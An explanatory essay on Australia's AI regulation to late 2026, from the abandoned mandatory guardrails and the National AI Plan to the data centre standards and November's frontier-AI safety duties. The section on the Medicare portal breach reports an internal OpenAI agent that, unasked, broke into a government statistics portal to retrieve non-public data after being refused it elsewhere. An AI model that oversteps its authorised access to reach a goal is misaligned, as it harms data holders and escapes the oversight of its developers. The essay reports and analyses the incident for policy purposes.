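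*Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies must assess their risks in writing every year and identify design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new risks. They must do more to protect under-18s from pornography and from material about suicide and eating disorders. Users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds and will have to prove their age to see pornography. The law also covers games, apps and AI chatbots, so it imposes binding safety duties on some AI companies, though only for harm to users online.

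Labor lacked a Senate majority and made a deal with the Greens, who had the maximum fine raised from $109 million to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue, which is billions of dollars for the largest companies. Users also gained a right to sue platforms (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026). Albanese told the House that the law placed "the onus on the tech platforms" (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). Angus Taylor called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it. The American ambassador, David Brat, objected that vague definitions of harm and enormous fines would push companies into removing lawful speech. That incentive is real, because under this law a company risks far less by removing too much than by removing too little.

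### Mandatory guardrails

Labor's first AI policy came from Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science. In June 2023 his department began a public consultation on whether existing laws were adequate. Privacy, consumer and discrimination law already applied to AI, but mostly after something had gone wrong. In January 2024 the government accepted that high-risk uses needed rules that would apply earlier. Husic published a detailed proposal for mandatory guardrails in September.

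These would have covered AI in high-risk settings, judged by how severely and how widely it could affect people's rights, health, safety or legal position. They would also have covered general-purpose models so capable that nobody could foresee all their uses. That category would have included frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them.

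The developer of such a system, and any organisation using it, would have had ten duties:

- make somebody accountable for compliance
- identify and manage risks
- protect the system and control the quality of its data
- test it before release and monitor it afterwards
- keep it under meaningful human oversight
- tell people when AI is making decisions about them or producing what they see
- let affected people challenge the outcome
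- share information with other companies in the supply chain
- keep records that outsiders can check
- assess and certify compliance

An employer that used AI to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to have it tested for bias, tell applicants about it, and let rejected applicants contest the result. Husic also published a voluntary standard with almost the same list. The proposal left open whether the mandatory version would amend existing laws or be a new act, and Husic came to favour a new act.

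Husic never introduced an AI act. After the May 2025 election, Labor's Right dropped him from the ministry in a deal over how many places each state's members would get. The factions choose who serves and the prime minister assigns the portfolios, so Albanese did not remove Husic over AI. But he gave the industry portfolio to Tim Ayres, a former union official from the Left, who was much less interested in an AI act. In August the Productivity Commission recommended that the government pause the guardrails until it had checked existing laws for gaps.

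### The National AI Plan

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan aimed to capture the economic opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. It contained no mandatory guardrails and no AI act. The government would rely on existing laws to deal with the risks and strengthen them where necessary, and a new institute would advise on where changes were needed.

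The government had dropped the guardrails rather than delayed them, since the plan set no date for returning to them and contained no replacement. Under the guardrails, a company would have had to test a high-risk system before using it, but the plan left companies to do so only if an existing law required it.

"We blinked in the face of Donald Trump," Husic told Four Corners, a program on the Australian public broadcaster ABC, in June 2026. He said ministers were already under attack from Trump and Elon Musk over the social media law and decided to avoid a second fight. Ayres replied that the decision had nothing to do with the Trump administration, and cited the social media law as proof that Labor would regulate big technology companies when it wanted to. The law does show some willingness to annoy Washington, but it does not answer Husic's claim that the reaction to it had made his colleagues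 more timid.

Husic had been out of the ministry for months when the plan appeared, however, so he was not present for the final decision. Domestic reasons alone could explain it, since productivity was poor, the government wanted investment in data centres, and its own economic advisers had recommended the pause. American pressure may also have contributed, but Husic's testimony alone cannot establish how much.

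Ayres also defended the decision on its merits, saying he doubted that an act developed in 2026 would still be adequate in 2027, let alone 2030. That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but it applies poorly to most of the guardrails, since a duty to test a system or keep records does not go out of date with each new model. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, attacked the plan's reliance on existing law. The plan cited "robust privacy protections", but Santow told Four Corners that privacy law was "dangerously out of date" and that Parliament had largely drafted it before the internet.

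### The AI Safety Institute

Australia promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to create an AI safety institute. Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced $29.9 million in funding for it on 25 November 2025, a week before the plan. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Ayres said the institute would be part of his department. It would test and monitor AI models and advise the government on gaps in its laws and capabilities.

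The institute opened in early 2026 under Kate Conroy, with some staff from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. In May it signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share testing methods and expertise. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech from mid-2026, Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He named no models and gave no results, so outsiders could not yet judge the work. He gave more detail about two research projects. One, with the Gradient Institute, is about what can go wrong when AI agents belonging to different businesses interact. The other, led by the national science agency CSIRO, is about how people can check that very capable systems do what their operators intend.

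Charlton said the institute "works closely with regulators without being a regulator itself". It cannot fine a company or stop a release, so if it finds a dangerous flaw, it has to persuade the developer to fix it or find an agency with the power to act. Charlton presented this division of labour as an advantage, because regulators of medicines, workplaces and consumer products already understand their industries. That works well for AI in a medical device, but it is less clear which of those regulators would be responsible for a general-purpose model that could help somebody plan a cyberattack.

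### Albanese and the AI companies

AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, music and images, and in Australia they generally need permission to copy protected work for this purpose. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group, wanted an exemption for this kind of copying, known as text and data mining. Michelle Rowland, the attorney-general, ruled it out in October 2025, and Albanese left the announcement to her.

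Scott Farquhar, the council's chair, argued that training a model in Australia would mean making a deal with "every single recording artist in the entire world". Dean Ormston, head of the body that collects songwriters' royalties, called the lobbyists' proposal theft. The refusal strengthens Australian artists' position in negotiations, but it does not stop companies from training on their work in countries with looser rules. Armstrong (2026), in *Is Labor Trusting Big Tech Too Much?*, found a widespread belief that ministers disagreed, with Ayres and Charlton more sympathetic to the industry than Rowland and Tony Burke, the arts minister. Labor sources told her the differences were small. Rowland was still discussing other changes, including a cheaper way to pursue small copyright claims, with a group of artists and companies.

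Albanese spoke more directly in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, to generate sexualised images of real people without their consent. SBS News' *Albanese Criticizes the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Enable Exploitative Sexual Content* (2026) reports that he called the practice "abhorrent" and treated it as another example of social media companies failing to act responsibly towards society. The episode partly supports his ministers' reliance on existing law, because the eSafety Commissioner could already order the removal of such images. But the Commissioner can only order removal after the harm has occurred, while the abandoned guardrails would have required testing before release.

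Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, came to Canberra at the end of March, and Armstrong reported that he was due to meet Albanese and the treasurer, Jim Chalmers. During the visit, Anthropic and the government agreed on a memorandum of understanding, which Price (2026) called a "safety pact" in *Australia Makes AI Safety Deal with Anthropic*. They agreed to cooperate on the risks of powerful models and to "work together to capture the full benefits of AI for Australians". Anthropic also recognised the importance of expanding Australia's energy supply, with a focus on renewables. None of this is binding, so the government could not take Anthropic to court for doing less than it had said. Charlton spoke for the government about the agreement. Around the same time, Albanese was occupied with the fuel shortage and gave a rare address to the nation.

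Industry sources told Four Corners that Anthropic wanted 5 gigawatts of new computing capacity in Australia by 2030 and eventually 20. Alan Finkel, a former chief scientist, estimated that 20 gigawatts would require Australia to generate about 60 per cent more electricity than it does now. Anthropic would not comment on the figures but said it would cover its own costs. Three weeks after Amodei's visit, Albanese met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who announced a $25 billion investment in Australia.

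The government had published its expectations for data centres in March, just before these visits. It would give priority to projects that brought economic benefits, supported clean energy and served the national interest. Ayres said this would prevent a "race to the bottom" on water and electricity, a real danger when states compete for the same projects. But the expectations were only guidance. A company that ignored them might wait longer for approval but would break no law, and state governments make many of the decisions anyway. David Pocock, an independent senator, wanted the government to regulate instead. Husic mocked the related hope that foreign AI models would adopt Australian values, saying it "melts in the heat of big tech obstinacy".

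By mid-2026 the government's public position on AI had moved from "notably cautious to forward leaning" (Middleton, 2026, *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*). The technology industry complained that the policy was incoherent. Some in Labor wanted legal exemptions to attract frontier AI companies, while others wanted to "put the whole thing in a box". Albanese took charge of the debate himself in July, shortly before the party's national conference.

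## Moving to binding AI rules, July to December 2026

At the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese promised binding national rules for AI. The Australian Standards for AI would make March's voluntary expectations for data centres legally binding. He aimed to introduce the legislation to Parliament in early 2027. The plan then mostly covered electricity, water, land and copyright. The promise of binding safety rules for frontier models came in November, after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website.

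### The argument for acting first

Albanese began with the social media age limit. People had told him it was too late to act and that his opponents were too powerful, but he said more than 20 countries had now introduced age limits or were doing so. He asked his audience to imagine that governments had acted a decade earlier, and said they still had the chance to act early on AI.

"No Government can turn back the clock, or press pause," he said. He did not want to either, because Australia would lose the benefits and still face risks from abroad. But AI companies need land and a great deal of energy for their data centres, and Australia has plenty of land and sunlight. "That means we can set the terms," he said, provided the government did so before companies had built "whatever they want, wherever they want".

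The point about timing is mostly right, because imposing conditions after a data centre is built would deter the next investor, and the new demand for power and water would already be there. A government could still do it in principle, since nobody can move a finished data centre.

Albanese promised that large new data centres would have to:

- underwrite new power supply, including renewable generation
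- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out
- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
- minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure
- use energy as efficiently as possible
- follow rules on location, so that they do not compete with new housing

The second duty is hard to define. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours. A solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would need a capacity of 400 megawatts to produce the same amount, and it would produce nothing at night. Albanese therefore also wanted "firming", which means batteries or other backup. He did not specify whether companies must match their consumption over a year or hour by hour, and the effect on household bills depends heavily on which rule applies. Even so, in *Television interview* that evening, he answered "Yes" when Sarah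 Ferguson of the ABC's 7.30 program asked whether he could guarantee that Australians would escape the higher bills seen near American data centres.

Albanese promised that writers, musicians, artists and journalists would control the use of their work in AI training and its price. "Anything less, is theft," he said. He did not explain how the law would give them this control. Two days later, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) still described copyright reform as unresolved.

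The Office of AI started work the same day in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It coordinates the design of the standards and brings together work that had been spread across energy, copyright, employment, education and security. Albanese said final decisions would stay with Cabinet. Ayres and Charlton kept their roles.

Albanese said little about the safety of the models themselves. He mentioned the risks that chatbots pose to children, propaganda by extremists and foreign states, and the use of AI in defence. He did not propose testing frontier models or requiring their developers to report dangerous behaviour. "The real issues AI presents are not technical ones," he said, but economic, legal, social and moral. The Attorney-General's Department listed ministers' safety priorities, which included the digital duty of care, privacy reform, workplace safety and consumer protection.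 These are worthwhile, but they mostly concern how businesses use AI rather than the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes.

### Critics inside and outside Labor

Husic, whose mandatory guardrails the government had abandoned, attacked the plan from inside Labor. The headline of SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) included the words "doomed to failure". Albanese wanted AI companies to earn "social licence", or public acceptance, which Husic also considered almost meaningless for such a powerful technology.

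Albanese told Ferguson that social licence was "what companies want" and that he was regulating as well. He added that Husic would not know this because it had been a Cabinet process, which belittled Husic more than it answered him. People may happily accept a data centre whose operator pays for its electricity without knowing anything about the model running inside it.

The argument from geography has a larger gap, because Australians can use a model trained and run in another country, where rules about Australian data centres do not apply. Albanese's leverage is therefore strong on power prices, water and land, where the harm occurs near the data centre, but weak on copyright, because companies can train elsewhere, and weaker still on model safety. Even his leverage over data centres depends on companies wanting to build them in Australia.

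Anthropic had said that its investment would depend on certainty about copyright. Ferguson asked whether Albanese was telling companies like Anthropic to negotiate with every rights holder, which the companies considered unrealistic. "Well, that's exactly right," Albanese said, adding that a few major operators dominate the music industry. Their dominance would make many of the deals easier, but it would do little to help a company seeking permission from thousands of individual writers. When Ferguson asked if he would let Anthropic walk away, Albanese said only that he was confident of significant investment.

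Ferguson also pointed out that Canada and Britain were spending public money on their own computing capacity. Albanese replied that investment in Australia would be overwhelmingly private and that national rules would protect sovereignty. But in the speech he had cited the publicly owned broadband network as a model of sovereignty. Conditions on a foreign company's data centre give the government much less control than ownership would.

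The unions got less than the artists. The Australian Council of Trade Unions wanted enforceable agreements requiring employers to consult workers before introducing AI, but Albanese would not endorse this. He said that successful businesses bring their workforce with them, and encouraged workers to help shape a change that was happening anyway. This would not help workers whose employers refuse to consult them.

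*Australian AI Update*, from the law firm White & Case, treated the July plan as a reversal of the earlier move towards voluntary standards and predicted enforceable duties specific to AI. That was correct for data centres, but the plan did not restore Husic's guardrails for high-risk uses of AI.

### What the states agreed

Albanese took the plan to National Cabinet in late August because he needed the states to cooperate on planning approvals and did not want companies to play them off against each other, as organisers of sporting events do.

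The leaders agreed to work together on national AI laws, to be passed by the federal Parliament, that would protect water, energy systems and power prices and put data centres in suitable places. In *Press conference*, Albanese said he expected draft legislation by the end of the year and that the Commonwealth could act under its corporations power. This constitutional power lets Parliament make laws about foreign companies as well as Australian trading and financial ones. It gives the government a way to regulate an overseas AI developer directly, although collecting a fine from a company with few assets in Australia could still be difficult.

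Queensland and the Northern Territory wanted flexibility. David Crisafulli, Queensland's premier, said his state owned its power generation, transmission and distribution, so it could control its own energy mix. Albanese accepted that a state with surplus power might make it available to data centres. He described the result as a common position that recognised differences between states and avoided "eight different systems". The position was looser than the single standard he had seemed to promise in July, and the leaders left the size of the exceptions to be set in the legislation.

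### Human control and a pact between the great powers

Albanese spent part of September in the United States, meeting technology companies and campaigning for a seat on the United Nations Security Council. While there, he joined the leaders of Canada, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the European Commission in a statement on AI. *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, quotes their warning that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". The leaders also wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and that efforts to contain the risks were not keeping up with the technology.

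This was a clear change of emphasis from July, when Albanese talked mostly about who would pay for electricity. But the statement created no inspectors or penalties, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

He also called on those two countries to agree to a global pact, like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with rules to ensure that humans "remain in control". Under that treaty, in force since 1970, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and international inspectors check their nuclear material. The comparison makes sense in one respect, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated much of the treaty before other countries joined.

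Verification would be harder for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a trained model is a file that somebody can copy in hours. They would have a better chance of monitoring the chips and large data centres that companies need to train models. That is a better use of Albanese's July point about AI's physical footprint than he made of it, but Washington and Beijing would have to let inspectors in. Trump had just said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he had no interest in a cautious approach.

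### The Medicare portal breach

During the same trip, Albanese's office learned of a case involving Australian health data. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

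OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access. The direct harm was therefore small, but it is worrying that nobody had asked the agent to break in and that its developer took weeks to notice.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delays through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, and it used an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber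 security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

News of the breach took 92 days to reach Albanese's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI had recorded what its agent had done, another 29 before it told anybody in Australia, and nine more inside the Australian government. A law requiring companies to report incidents quickly would mainly shorten the second delay. Shortening the first would require companies to monitor their agents while they run, and the government was responsible for the third.

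Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the incident was "completely unacceptable". He said its direct implications were minor but warned that a similar failure elsewhere could be more serious, and he used the case to argue for global safeguards. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* that experts wanted further action within Australia, including stronger regulation. Some called for OpenAI to be prosecuted.

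On 24 September the government published the terms of a rapid review that his department would conduct with the cyber security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered the duties of AI companies to report incidents, how agencies share information, whether existing offences and penalties are adequate, and the security of government systems. By the next day, mandatory breach reporting was a possible part of the 2027 legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

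### The November announcement

On 10 November Albanese announced that the new law would set safety and security duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and that a regulator would enforce them. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator could impose "significant penalties", but Albanese did not specify how large they would be. The AI Safety Institute, which until then could only advise and persuade, would carry out the evaluations.

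The plan already included safety before the breach. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) notes that a September consultation paper covering data centres of 30 megawatts or more also proposed safety conditions for frontier AI training, including incident reporting. The breach gave the government a strong reason to go further, but it is unclear how much of the November plan would have appeared without it.

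Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so accepting it means only that officials will consider the idea. Albanese made a firmer commitment to incident reporting in his own announcement, but that too needs legislation.

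| Measure | July plan | November plan | Position on 6 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office of AI | Set up on 15 July | Took part in the rapid review | Operating |
| Data centre duties | Power, grid costs, water and location | Remain part of the standards | Need legislation |
| Copyright in AI training | Creators control use and price | No new mechanism | Legal details unsettled |
| Model evaluation | None | Independent checks by the AI Safety Institute | Needs legislation |
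| Security controls and incident reporting | None | Mandatory for frontier companies | Need legislation |
| AI regulator | None | Significant penalties for breaches | Needs legislation |
| New criminal offences | None | Government to consider options | No decision on the offences |

Under the July plan, a company would accept Albanese's conditions in return for permission to build. In November he instead proposed conditions on doing business in Australia at all, which in principle would also apply to a company whose computers are overseas. That largely answers the objection about foreign data centres, if the government can enforce the law against companies that might prefer to leave a fairly small market.

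Whether the law would have applied to the Medicare breach depends on how it is drafted. The agent was an internal model, so a duty to submit products for testing before their release in Australia would not have covered it. The promised security controls at every stage of development are more useful, because they could cover models that a company uses only for its own research. Parliament would need to write that scope into the law explicitly, or companies will have an incentive to read it narrowly.

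Testing also requires skilled people, and Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society represents technology workers and so has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one, because the AI Safety Institute would have only a small budget to examine systems from some of the richest companies in the world.

The possible changes to criminal law go further than anything in July. Serious offences usually require proof that somebody intended the harm or knowingly took the risk, and OpenAI said its agent's breach was unintentional. Under a "failure to prevent" offence, prosecutors could charge a company whose model had engaged in harmful conduct if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Tony Burke, the home affairs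 minister, said companies should not be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The review also suggested criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

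The government did not publish the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Outsiders cannot check his claim, and the emails tabled two weeks later do not support the "enormous sense of confidence" he recommended.

Australia was not among the countries that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, the day before Albanese's announcement. The original government signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Three of these governments had joined Albanese's statement in September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also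 signed, and the call remained open to others. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call lacked enforcement power. Albanese's plan would have legal force if Parliament passed it, so signing the call would have added little to Australia's own protection, though it might have helped his case for common international rules.

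A narrower duty will take effect on 10 December, before any of the new standards. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. According to Neely, the privacy regulator advises that the duty applies even if a human checks the result. Unlike Husic's guardrails, the rule does not give the people affected a right to challenge the result.
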